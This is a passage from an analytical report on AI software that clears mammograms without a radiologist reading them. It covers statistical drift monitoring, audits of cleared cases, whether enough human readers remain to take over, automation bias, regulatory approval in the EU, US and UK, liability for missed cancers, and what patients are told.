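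The design is sensible, but outsiders can't judge how well it works. Vara has not published the limits, the statistical tests behind them, or how long a signal must stay abnormal before ATMON acts. It has also not published how often ATMON has returned a site to human reading, how many of those alarms were false, or how quickly it detects a fault introduced on purpose. Vara says most of what it learns from running its software "stays inside the company".

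Vara released anonymised records of the PRAIM cases, and Byng, Bunk and colleagues reported an early result from its live monitoring. The odds of finding a cancer were 11% higher when radiologists used the AI, with a confidence interval from 6% lower to 31% higher. This result concerns the benefit of AI-assisted reading and does not test the alarms.

A screening service can publish the performance limits its software must meet. Vasilev, Rumyantsev and colleagues do this in *Implementation of an artificial intelligence-based system for mammography* for software used across Moscow, where radiologists still read every exam. The software had to be more than 80% accurate, stay within 10% of the accuracy its maker claimed, and leave less than 10% of exams unprocessed. It missed the last limit in one month out of 25, when it left 11.1% unprocessed. These limits would be too loose for software that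 clears cases without a radiologist reading them, but publishing them allows anyone to challenge them.

### Seven cancers a month

Suppose a site screens 1,000 women a month and finds 7 cancers on average. The number varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about √7, or 2.6, so months with 4 or 10 cancers are unremarkable. If a fault halved detection, the site would find 3.5 a month on average, and many months would still look normal.

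The site could raise an alarm whenever it finds two cancers or fewer in a month. If the expected number of detections halved, the alarm would go off in only 32% of months, so there is a 31% chance that the drop would go unnoticed for three months. The rule would also cause a false alarm about once every three years. That seems tolerable for one site, but a programme with 100 such sites would have about three false alarms a month.

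A cumulative-sum chart does better by adding up small shortfalls. Kundu, Doo and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI*, use a version that subtracts an allowance from the expected value so that ordinary variation doesn't build up. With an expected 7 cancers and an allowance of 2, the calculation for this site is

new total = old total + 5 − cancers found this month

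The total is reset to zero whenever it would become negative, and the alarm goes off when it reaches 5. If the site finds 4, 3, 5 and 3 cancers in successive months, the total is 1, 3, 3 and then 5. The alarm goes off in the fourth month, although no single month looked alarming.

| Alarm rule | Average time between false alarms | Average time to notice a halving |
|---|---|---|
| Two cancers or fewer in a month | 2.8 years | 3.1 months |
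| One cancer or none in a month | 11 years | 7.4 months |
| Cumulative sum reaches 5 | 9 years | 3.7 months |

The chart detects the fault in half the time the stricter monthly rule takes, with only slightly more false alarms. The site must still wait a few weeks for each month's biopsy results.

Kundu and colleagues found that their charts detected a fall in sensitivity quickly and with few false alarms. But their simulated batches of 1,000 images each contained about 34 positives, and they knew the right answers immediately. A real site has fewer cancers and has to wait for the right answers. The alarm level also matters. In *KAISEN* (2026), which tests such charts on models that predict 16 diseases, doubling the alarm level cut the number of runs with a false alarm from 11 to 3 out of 48 but raised the number of missed shifts from 7 to 10.

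A halving of detection would be disastrous, but a smaller fault is more plausible and much harder to notice. Suppose the software normally clears 2% of the cancers that radiologists would find, and this rises to 10%. Detection would fall only from 7.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 exams. The site would need about 130,000 exams, or nearly 11 years of screening, to have an 80% chance of noticing the drop with a 5% risk of a false alarm.

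### Pooling sites and watching faster signals

England screens that many women in about three weeks, so combining data from its sites can reveal a fault that affects every site. The American College of Radiology's Assess-AI registry lets practices compare their AI results with national benchmarks, according to AuntMinnie's *ACR launches AI quality registry*.

However, pooling can hide a fault at one site. Ten sites like the one above would find about 70 cancers a month, give or take 8. If detection halved at one of them, the total would fall to 66.5, a drop too small to stand out from the usual variation. *Agent-Based Output Drift Detection for Breast Cancer Response Prediction* (Rafael-Palou, Munuera and colleagues, 2025) simulated several hospitals using a model that predicts how breast cancer responds to treatment. Monitoring each hospital separately scored 1.4% to 10.3% higher than monitoring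 their combined results, on a measure that penalises both missed shifts and false alarms. A screening programme should monitor both individual sites and pooled results. It should also group exams by scanner model and software version, since faults are often specific to the equipment.

The share of exams cleared shows a change much sooner than cancer detection does, because every exam counts towards it. In the earlier example of a scanner update, exams cleared rose from 550 to 650 a month. Chance variation is only about 16 exams either way, so managers who tracked that scanner separately would notice the rise within a month, and probably within a week or two.

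But a steady share of cleared exams doesn't prove that the software is still finding cancers. If it stopped recognising one kind of tumour, the site might clear only one extra exam a month. Onieva, Louis and colleagues (2022), in *Model Drift Analysis in Real-World Use*, followed DeepHealth's software at 66 American sites over a year and 303,222 exams. The share of exams it called suspicious each month stayed within 1.5 percentage points, and they concluded that there was no significant drift. That is good evidence that the scores were stable overall, but not that the software found the same share of cancers or that every site was stable. Dolin and colleagues recommend testing separately for changes in the data and for loss of performance.

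Agreement between radiologists and the software is another quick signal. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues, 2026) tracked it, along with changes in the images and the AI's results, in a simulation with chest X-rays at two NHS trusts. Agreement rose over three months at one trust, which the researchers took as a sign that readers were starting to trust the AI too much. A monitoring system that counted rising agreement as an improvement would have missed this. The study lost some raw monitoring data because the platform kept it for only 30 days and the team extracted one trust's data too late.

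### Finding the cancers that nobody looks for

When no radiologist reads a case, the software's decision can't be compared with a radiologist's. Cleared women don't have biopsies either, so programme staff quickly find out whether the women referred have cancer, but not whether the women cleared do. This is called the verification gap. If the software starts clearing more women who have cancer, the results for referred women can look as good as ever.

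*Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) describes a partial solution for monitoring AI that works alongside radiologists, in which a language model extracts diagnoses from their reports and compares them with the AI's results. This doesn't work for mammograms that no radiologist reads, because they have no report to compare. The main alternatives are to have people read a sample of cleared cases, check cancer registries for the women who were cleared, or run the software on test cases with known answers.

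Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, propose the first of these for chest X-rays. Radiologists would report a random selection of the images that AI had called normal. For mammograms, this takes a great deal of reading. If the example site clears 550 exams a month and the software clears 2% of the cancers that readers would find, about 1 cleared exam in 3,900 contains such a cancer. The last column below assumes that the site audits a tenth of its cleared exams, or 55 a month:

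| Basis of the estimate | Audited exams per missed cancer found | Average wait at one site |
|---|---|---|
| Vara in PRAIM | 5,800 | 9 years |
| Example site, 2% of cancers cleared | 3,900 | 6 years |
| Transpara in Spain | 1,800 | 2.7 years |
| Example site after a fault, 10% of cancers cleared | 770 | 14 months |

One site therefore learns almost nothing about missed cancers from its own audit, but a national audit could detect the fault within a month or two. If England cleared 55% of its exams unread and audited 5% of those, readers would check about 59,000 exams a year. They would find roughly one missed cancer a month normally and six after the fault. Reading each audited exam twice would use only 5% of the readings saved.

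The programme could find more missed cancers by concentrating on cleared exams that scored just below the threshold. It would also need a random sample to find cancers that the software scored very low. Auditors should receive these exams mixed in with their ordinary work, because a visible "normal" tag may make readers less careful, as it perhaps did in PRAIM. Even then, the audit won't find cancers that both the software and the auditors miss.

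Audits need far fewer cases for skin lesions, because about 1 in 200 of the lesions DERM clears is a cancer, by the company's figures. *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology* recommends a second read of every cleared case until the system has met its targets for at least six months at two or more sites. After that, it recommends relying partly on searches for patients who come back with the same lesion. A hospital could instead check a small random sample of cleared cases permanently, which would cost little and show whether a later version had become worse.

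Using cancer registries requires no extra reading, and they can include cancers diagnosed at other hospitals and cancers that an auditor would have missed. However, the data can be delayed by up to three years, and somebody must still review the old images to see whether the cancer was visible. Local records are not enough, because they can omit interval cancers. Kelly and colleagues found that some screening services' databases lacked these cancers, so they added known cases to match the rates in a national system.

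Seeded test cases give the fastest answer. A programme could send 200 old mammograms with known cancers through the whole system under invented names. If the software normally clears 4 of them and suddenly clears 20, something is wrong. This would catch a faulty model update or results filed in the wrong record, but not a change in the scanners, because the old images stay the same. The programme should keep the test cases secret from the manufacturer and replace them regularly, or developers may tune the software to them.

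These methods compensate for each other's weaknesses. Seeded cases can detect a software fault within a day, a pooled audit can detect a rise in missed cancers within months, and registry data show years later how many cancers the audit missed.

### Whether people can take over again

An alarm is useful only if people are available to read the mammograms. The hypothetical programme from the hazard analysis screens 100,000 women a year, and clearing 55% of exams without human reading cuts the number of human readings from 200,000 to 90,000. If each reader does the NHS minimum of 5,000 a year, the programme needs 18 readers instead of 40.

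If the programme let the other 22 readers go and then had to stop clearing mammograms unread everywhere, the remaining 18 could double-read the mammograms of only 865 of the roughly 1,920 women who attend each week. Within two weeks, new patients would have to wait more than two weeks for a result. Even reading every mammogram once would take 100,000 readings a year, more than the 18 readers can do.

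The programme would also have to recheck the mammograms that the software cleared while the fault went unnoticed. If that lasted two months, the software would have cleared about 9,200 women. Reading their mammograms twice would take all 18 readers more than ten weeks, even if they read no new cases.

Returning a single site to human reading is much easier. If one of ten equal sites stops unread clearing, the programme's readers have only 12% more work, which they could share for a while. ATMON's site-by-site approach is therefore realistic for a local fault, such as a scanner change. A fault in the AI model could affect every site at once, so the approach would then be realistic only if the programme had kept a reserve of readers.

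Vara compares its system to an autopilot that tells pilots when to take back control, but an airliner always has its pilots on board, while a screening programme may not have radiologists ready to take over. Radiologists from outside the programme may also be hard to find. Nash and colleagues put the UK's shortage of radiologists at 30% and expect it to reach 40% by 2028. They also warn that radiologists who rarely see normal images may become worse at recognising them, and suggest giving them some at random, which an audit would do.

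A programme could reasonably keep 25 readers instead of 18. In an emergency, they could read every mammogram once and a quarter of them twice. That would be worse than ordinary double reading, but women would still get their results. The seven extra readers would cost about a third of the staff savings, and the programme should include that cost when it decides whether clearing mammograms unread is worthwhile.

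### Fresh checks after an update

Most programmes know in advance when software will change, so they needn't wait for an alarm. The Royal College of Radiologists' draft *Practical guidance to Post-market surveillance of Artificial Intelligence tools* advises particular vigilance after changes to the AI model, scanners or image-processing software. It notes that since October 2024, British providers have had to keep an inventory of software that helps to interpret X-rays, including the current version and the year they installed it. The year is too vague to connect a change in scores with an update, so a programme needs to know the date and the scanners affected.

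The Moscow team repeated its accuracy test whenever the developers changed the model's architecture or core functions, but not when they changed only the program's appearance. The developers claimed an accuracy of 92% for the fifth update, but it scored 81% on the test and failed. The next update passed with 90%. The test used only 100 mammograms, half of them with cancer, so it could detect a large problem but could not show that a version was safe enough to clear cases without a human reading them.

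A programme that clears cases unread could set these rules:

| Change | Check before unread clearing resumes |
|---|---|
| New version of the model | Run both versions on the same recent exams. Radiologists read every exam that only the new version clears. The new version must also clear none of at least 150 known cancers |
| New scanner, or an update to its software | Radiologists read all exams from that scanner until about 1,000 new scores show whether the threshold still fits |
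| Change to the network or records system | Staff send test exams through the whole system and check that each result reaches the right record |
| Change to the screen layout only | No new accuracy test, but staff check that warnings still appear |

A thousand exams from a new scanner would contain only about seven cancers. That is enough exams to show whether the software is clearing an unusual share of them, but too few cancers to show whether it still detects tumours on that scanner. The programme should therefore audit more of the cases the software clears for some months afterwards.

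The programme should also install a new model at one or two sites first. The other sites then provide a comparison, and if the new version is faulty, the programme will have enough human readers to take over from it.

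## Human oversight, approval and responsibility for errors

A radiologist who reads a mammogram that software has classified as normal may find a cancer the software missed. The value of this check depends on how carefully the radiologist looks, and several experiments suggest that people look less carefully once they know the software's result.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's advice and disregard evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews the main experiments on it. In one, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on the BI-RADS scale and showed them a suggested grade for each. The radiologists thought the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had invented them. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

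| Radiologists | Right grade when the suggestion was right | Right grade when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures compare right advice with wrong advice, so they don't show how the radiologists would have done without advice. The advice was also wrong far more often than real software is, and no patient's care depended on the answers.

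Another experiment is more relevant to clearing cases because it includes cancers that the AI missed. Taib and colleagues tracked the eye movements of ten NHS readers as they read 60 mammograms with and without AI prompts. On the cancers the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them.

With the AI, readers caught 55% as many of these cancers as they did alone. The ratio was similar in real screening in PRAIM, the large German study, where radiologists in the AI group found cancer in tagged mammograms 56% as often as those in the control group. The similarity may be a coincidence, since the PRAIM groups were not randomised and the eye-tracking study was small.

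Even a biased check finds some cancers. In the earlier illustration, software labelled 60,000 mammograms normal, and 14 of them came from women with cancer. At the rates in the eye-tracking study, one reader would find about ten of the 14 cancers without the software and five or six with it. If nobody read the mammograms, all 14 women would get a normal result.

Readers may also recognise a problem and still follow the software. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* tested how trainee radiologists responded to wrong AI risk estimates in a breast-imaging simulation. In 19.4% of the cases where trainees had chosen the correct BI-RADS category, they changed the patient's management to match the AI.

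Training doctors about AI may not be enough to prevent this. Sánchez describes a trial of 44 doctors who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received advice with deliberate errors reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered advice. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have helped.

A service can also ask readers to form their own opinion before they see the software's marks. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*, by Conti, Capetti and colleagues, reports that radiologists in the Swedish MASAI trial read each mammogram this way. The trial did not test whether this order reduced bias.

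### Loss of skill

Readers who rely on software may also get worse at working without it. The only direct evidence Sánchez found comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to spot adenomas. In 1,443 examinations done without AI, the share in which the doctor found an adenoma fell from 28.4% in the three months before AI was introduced to 22.4% in the three months after.

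The doctors may have lost some vigilance, but the patients could also have differed between the two periods. The study doesn't show whether any loss would last. In a separate randomised trial, AI raised the detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8%, so a clinic might accept some loss of skill if the software rarely fails.

If software clears mammograms that no radiologist reads, it could affect radiologists' skill differently, because it changes which cases they see. In the hypothetical programme from the hazard analysis, about 7 in 1,000 women have a cancer that readers would find. If software clears 55% of the mammograms and 2% of those cancers, the mammograms left for radiologists contain about 15 such cancers per 1,000. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* warns that a change in prevalence may unconsciously alter how readily radiologists flag a case. Jia and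 colleagues add that trainees normally learn from simple cases first. With too few normal scans to learn from, trainees might come to see disease where there is none.

### Checking each case or supervising the system

"Human oversight" can mean that a person reviews every case, or that a person supervises the system and can stop it. These people catch different mistakes:

| Role | Can catch | Will probably not notice |
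|---|---|---|
| Reader of each case | A visible tumour, or a note about a lump | A slow rise in missed cancers across the programme |
| Supervisor of the system | A faulty update, or a threshold that no longer suits a scanner | One woman's tumour among thousands of cleared cases |

The Epic Sepsis Model, an American system for predicting sepsis, shows why reviewing individual cases is not enough. Hundreds of hospitals used it before anyone evaluated it independently. When researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false. Clinicians had seen the alerts one patient at a time, so they could not judge the model's overall accuracy.

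When a screening programme clears women's cases without a human reading them, those women have only the second kind of oversight. The supervisor needs the data described in the monitoring scheme and the authority to stop the system clearing cases this way, even if that delays results. A supervisor who only receives a monthly report provides little protection.

### The dispute over autonomy

In 2020 the leaders of the American College of Radiology (ACR) and the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) wrote to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), asking it to hold off on creating an approval route for autonomous AI in radiology (Ridley, *ACR, RSNA call on FDA to hold off on autonomous AI*). They argued that scanners and patients vary too much between hospitals, and that nobody had a reliable way to check an algorithm's performance over time. Software would also have to use clinical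 context and notice unexpected findings as well as a physician does, and they believed "this level of safety is a long way off."

They objected to only some kinds of autonomy, and suggested starting with software that looks for undiagnosed conditions such as osteoporosis in scans taken for other reasons. A mistake by this software is less dangerous because a radiologist still reads the scan.

The American College of Radiology (ACR) later took a less absolute position. In its *ACR Response to OSTP RFI on AI Regulatory Reforms* (2025), the ACR calls autonomous systems "hypothetical" and says that clinics should deploy them only under the oversight of qualified users, who should take responsibility for the results. The letter does not specify whether those users must read every case. In its *ACR Comment Letter Clinical AI Guidance* (2026), the ACR defines a qualified user as someone who could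 do the same task without the AI.

This condition would exclude one of the main uses of autonomous AI, which is testing patients where no specialist is available. IDx-DR, the software that checks for diabetic eye disease, does this in primary care. In its trial of 900 people, it had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7% without a specialist checking its answers.

The American College of Radiology (ACR) Council has since approved recommended practices for imaging AI, according to the college's *First practice parameter for imaging AI* (2026). AuntMinnie's *RANZCR urges radiology AI oversight* reports that radiologists in Australia and New Zealand also want close supervision.

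Jia and colleagues argue that involving a human in every decision can be a poor safeguard. They say there is little evidence that clinicians with AI perform better overall, that AI advice can bias them, and that checking every answer adds to the work of already overstretched staff. The ACR also says in its 2026 letter that radiologists often spend extra time checking AI results.

The York claim about accuracy is too pessimistic for mammography. In MASAI, where a radiologist read every scan, sensitivity was higher with AI than without it. The claim has better support in other kinds of diagnosis. Sánchez describes a trial in which 50 doctors worked through written cases. Their median score was 76% with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

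The accuracy argument also doesn't apply to cases that the software would clear, because a human reader can only add referrals to them. People can miss cancers by overruling a suspicious result, as the British arbitrators did for 93 women. Concern about bias is therefore a reason to change how people handle suspicious cases rather than to leave those the software would clear unread.

The argument that checking these mammograms wastes radiologists' time is stronger. In PRAIM, radiologists needed thousands of readings to find each cancer among the mammograms the AI had tagged as normal. That time might prevent more harm if they spent it on more suspicious cases or on women who would otherwise wait months for screening.

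The Swiss results on Philips machines showed that the radiology societies were right to be concerned about equipment. But this is a reason to approve autonomous software only for machines on which it has been tested. A programme can also partly address their argument about clinical context by sending every woman who reports a symptom to a radiologist.

### Approval in Europe

A company needs a CE mark under the Medical Device Regulation to sell medical software in the European Union. The software's class depends on how much harm a wrong decision could do. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment is normally in class IIa. It is in class IIb if a decision based on it could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health, and in class III if it could cause death or irreversible deterioration.

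Vara's mammography software is in class IIb, and DERM, the skin-cancer software, is in class III. The difference is hard to explain from the wording of the classification rules alone, because a missed breast cancer can also be fatal. The manufacturer proposes the class, and may argue that a screening programme leaves other chances to find the cancer.

For both classes, a notified body must examine the product before sale. This is an independent organisation that a national government has authorised to assess devices. It audits how the company designs and updates its software, and reviews the technical file, including the risk analysis, the clinical evidence and the monitoring plan. It does not normally run its own trial. The certificate it issues lasts up to five years, and it audits the company at least once a year during that time.

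The manufacturer of a Class III device must also normally carry out clinical investigations of that device, and must publish a summary of the safety and performance evidence. Manufacturers of Class IIb software like Vara's don't have to publish this summary. The Next Web notes that Vara has not named its notified body, so screening programmes cannot easily find out which evidence persuaded the assessors.

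A certificate permits a company to sell the software for a stated use. The notified body that issues it does not decide whether letting the software clear exams without a human reader is a good use of a programme's money and staff.

### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act also requires human oversight of high-risk systems, which include AI in medical devices that need a notified body's assessment. Under Article 14, people must be able to oversee the system effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, watch for faults, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority.

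The Act does not require a person to review every medical decision. It requires two people to confirm a result only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. A programme could therefore clear mammograms without a person reading them and still comply, provided that its supervisors could detect problems and intervene. Vara presents ATMON, its monitoring system, as the oversight the Act requires. An automatic switch back to human reading may help, but it can't replace the human supervisors the Act requires.

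The duty does not apply to these products yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it, along with the other main requirements for high-risk AI in medical devices, from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The stated reasons include late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

Software already on sale by August 2028 will have to comply only if its design changes significantly after that date. Software intended for public authorities, which may include many national screening programmes, must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. The new regulation also lets the European Commission limit duties that medical-device law already covers equally well, so the final requirements could be narrower.

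### Approval in the United States

The FDA does not appear to have authorised any software that clears mammograms unread or discharges patients with suspected cancer on its own. Its recent decisions on mammography concern other tasks:

| Product | What it does | Role of the radiologist |
|---|---|---|
| Lunit's tomosynthesis software, version 1.2, cleared in April 2026 | Helps to find cancer and can compare up to two earlier examinations | Reads every examination |
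| Mammo Risk, cleared in November 2026 | Predicts the risk of breast cancer over the next five years | Still reads the mammogram for cancer |
| Clairity Breast | Predicts five-year risk from the mammogram, separately from the reading | Still reads the mammogram for cancer |

*FDA Clears Updated Version of 3D Mammography Algorithm from Lunit* (Hall, 2026) and *Mammography News* (Hall, 2026) describe the first two products. Clairity Breast comes closest to autonomy because its result is not part of the radiologist's interpretation, according to AuntMinnie's *Clairity deploys AI for breast cancer risk prediction*. But Clairity Breast doesn't decide whether a woman has cancer now.

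Most radiology AI reaches the American market through the 510(k) process, in which the company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The first software to clear mammograms without a physician reading them would have no obvious equivalent, so it would probably need a De Novo review, the route IDx-DR took in 2018, or the stricter process for the riskiest devices. Federal mammography rules also require each report to name the physician who interpreted the images, so FDA authorisation might not be enough to make it legal to use the software this way.

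In April 2026 the FDA refused a request to exempt some radiology AI from review before sale, according to *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* in Becker's Hospital Review. The agency cited variable performance, false results and the limits of monitoring after sale. Vara's case for autonomy relies heavily on such monitoring, so a similar argument might be less persuasive in the United States.

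### Approval in the United Kingdom

Great Britain accepts the European CE mark as well as its own UKCA mark. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates devices and can act against unsafe ones. A company can therefore obtain permission to sell autonomous software even if the NHS has not decided to use it.

In England, the manufacturer must also meet the clinical safety standard DCB0129, and the hospital or other organisation that uses the software must meet DCB0160. Each standard requires a hazard log, a safety case and a clinical safety officer, who must be a registered clinician with training in risk management. Applying DCB0160 should reveal local dangers, such as a network that sends images late. Neither standard sets a maximum rate of missed cancers.

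A further obstacle for breast-screening software is that the UK National Screening Committee considers the evidence for AI too weak. The committee advises ministers in all four nations on whom to screen and how, and Vara's certificate does not change its position.

DERM did not need the committee's support, because its patients already have a suspicious lesion and are not taking part in screening. NICE and NHS England set the conditions for its use instead. As a result, English hospitals may discharge some people with suspected cancer without a clinician's review, while the screening programme still requires two people to read the mammograms of women who feel well.

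### Who answers for a missed cancer

When a radiologist overlooks a tumour, lawyers can ask whether a competent colleague would have seen it. If nobody read the scan, an injured patient has to look elsewhere for the mistake:

| Possible defendant | What the patient would usually have to prove | Likely defence |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | A defect in the software caused the injury | The software performed as well as the company had promised |
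| Hospital or screening programme | It chose, set up or monitored the software carelessly | It followed the instructions and national guidance |
| Supervising doctor | The doctor ignored a problem they should have acted on | Nothing in the data pointed to a problem |

A patient who sues the manufacturer under product-liability law does not have to prove carelessness. A new EU directive makes clear that software, including AI, counts as a product. The directive covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, and manufacturers can be held responsible for faulty updates. If the technology makes it too difficult to prove that a defect exists or that it caused the harm, a court may presume whichever of these the patient shows is likely.

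The patient still has to show that the software was defective. The legal test is whether it was as safe as people are entitled to expect, and every screening test misses some cancers. If a company promises that its software will clear at most 2% of the cancers readers would find, one missed cancer doesn't show that the company broke its promise. Evidence that the software cleared 10% of those cancers on one type of scanner would be much stronger, so patients may need the programme's monitoring data to make a claim.

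In Britain, the equivalent law is the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which applies to "goods". It is unclear whether software supplied over the internet qualifies. A British patient might therefore have to prove negligence, which means showing that someone owed them a duty, fell below a reasonable standard and caused the injury.

In *Penney v East Kent Health Authority*, the English Court of Appeal upheld a finding of negligence after screeners passed three women's abnormal smears as negative and the women developed cervical cancer. When software clears mammograms that no person has read, there is no individual screener whose reading can be judged, so a court would probably examine the decision to rely on the software. That decision would be hard to defend if the screening programme had made it against the National Screening Committee's advice.

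Proving that the delay caused harm can be just as difficult. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), a doctor wrongly dismissed a cancerous lump, and the patient's chance of long-term survival fell from 42% to 25%. He lost his claim for the reduced chance because he would probably not have survived even with prompt treatment. Breast cancer found at screening has a much better outlook. If a woman's chance of survival falls from 90% to 75% and she dies, her family can argue that earlier treatment would probably have saved her. If she is alive, she usually can't claim for the reduced chance alone, but she may be able to claim for any heavier treatment she needed because of the delay.

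When NHS patients sue, they usually sue the hospital trust rather than an individual doctor. Sánchez cites a September 2026 opinion article reporting that NHS Resolution, which handles these claims in England, has received its first claims in which AI may have played a part.

A doctor may be liable for following wrong AI advice or for rejecting correct advice. Jia and colleagues use the term "liability sink" for a clinician who takes all the blame for an error that AI largely caused, despite not knowing enough about the AI to judge its answer. They argue that autonomous clearing protects frontline clinicians from this, though clinicians who audit cases for the manufacturer could become liability sinks instead.

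The ACR's proposal that users take responsibility for autonomous systems could make the problem worse. It is reasonable to hold a radiologist responsible for ignoring an alarm, but not for a tumour in a scan that the programme marked as not needing to be read. The American Medical Association instead wants developers of autonomous AI to accept liability for its misdiagnoses and carry insurance.

Contracts can settle in advance how a manufacturer and a hospital will share the cost of claims. For such an agreement to work, the programme must record the software version, threshold and score for every cleared case. Without those records, both sides may be unable to show whether the model, the settings or a missing image caused an error.

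### What patients are told and what they can choose

The AI Act gives people a right to notice and an explanation when they are subject to certain listed high-risk uses of AI, such as recruitment and credit scoring. These rights generally do not extend to AI in medical devices. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) may help more, because it restricts decisions that a computer makes alone if they have legal or similarly significant effects.

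A normal screening result could well count as significant, because it ends the search for cancer until the next screen. If it does, the programme needs the woman's explicit consent or a law that permits the decision for an important public purpose. She must also have safeguards, normally including a way to obtain a human review. The United Kingdom loosened its version of these rules in 2025 but kept strict limits on automated decisions that use health data. Courts have not yet settled how either set of rules applies to mammograms that no human has read.

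Whatever the law requires, a programme could let women choose a human reading. If 10% of women in the hypothetical programme did so, human readers would have to do about 11,000 of the 110,000 readings the programme otherwise saves each year, which would take roughly two more readers. The extra work is modest, but women who know less about the system may be less likely to ask for a human reading.

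Women should also know how a human reading is likely to affect them. For every 5,800 tagged mammograms in PRAIM, radiologists found about one cancer and referred about 67 women needlessly. A woman who wants every chance of finding cancer may accept the risk of a needless referral, while one who dreads another biopsy may prefer to rely on the software's result.

An invitation letter could give these figures and explain that software may issue a normal result without a person looking at the images. The result letter should say if this happened, and ask the woman to see her GP about any new lump. In England, NHS organisations already have a legal duty to tell patients about safety incidents that cause significant harm. If a review later finds a visible cancer on a scan that software cleared, the hospital should also tell the woman that nobody read the scan.
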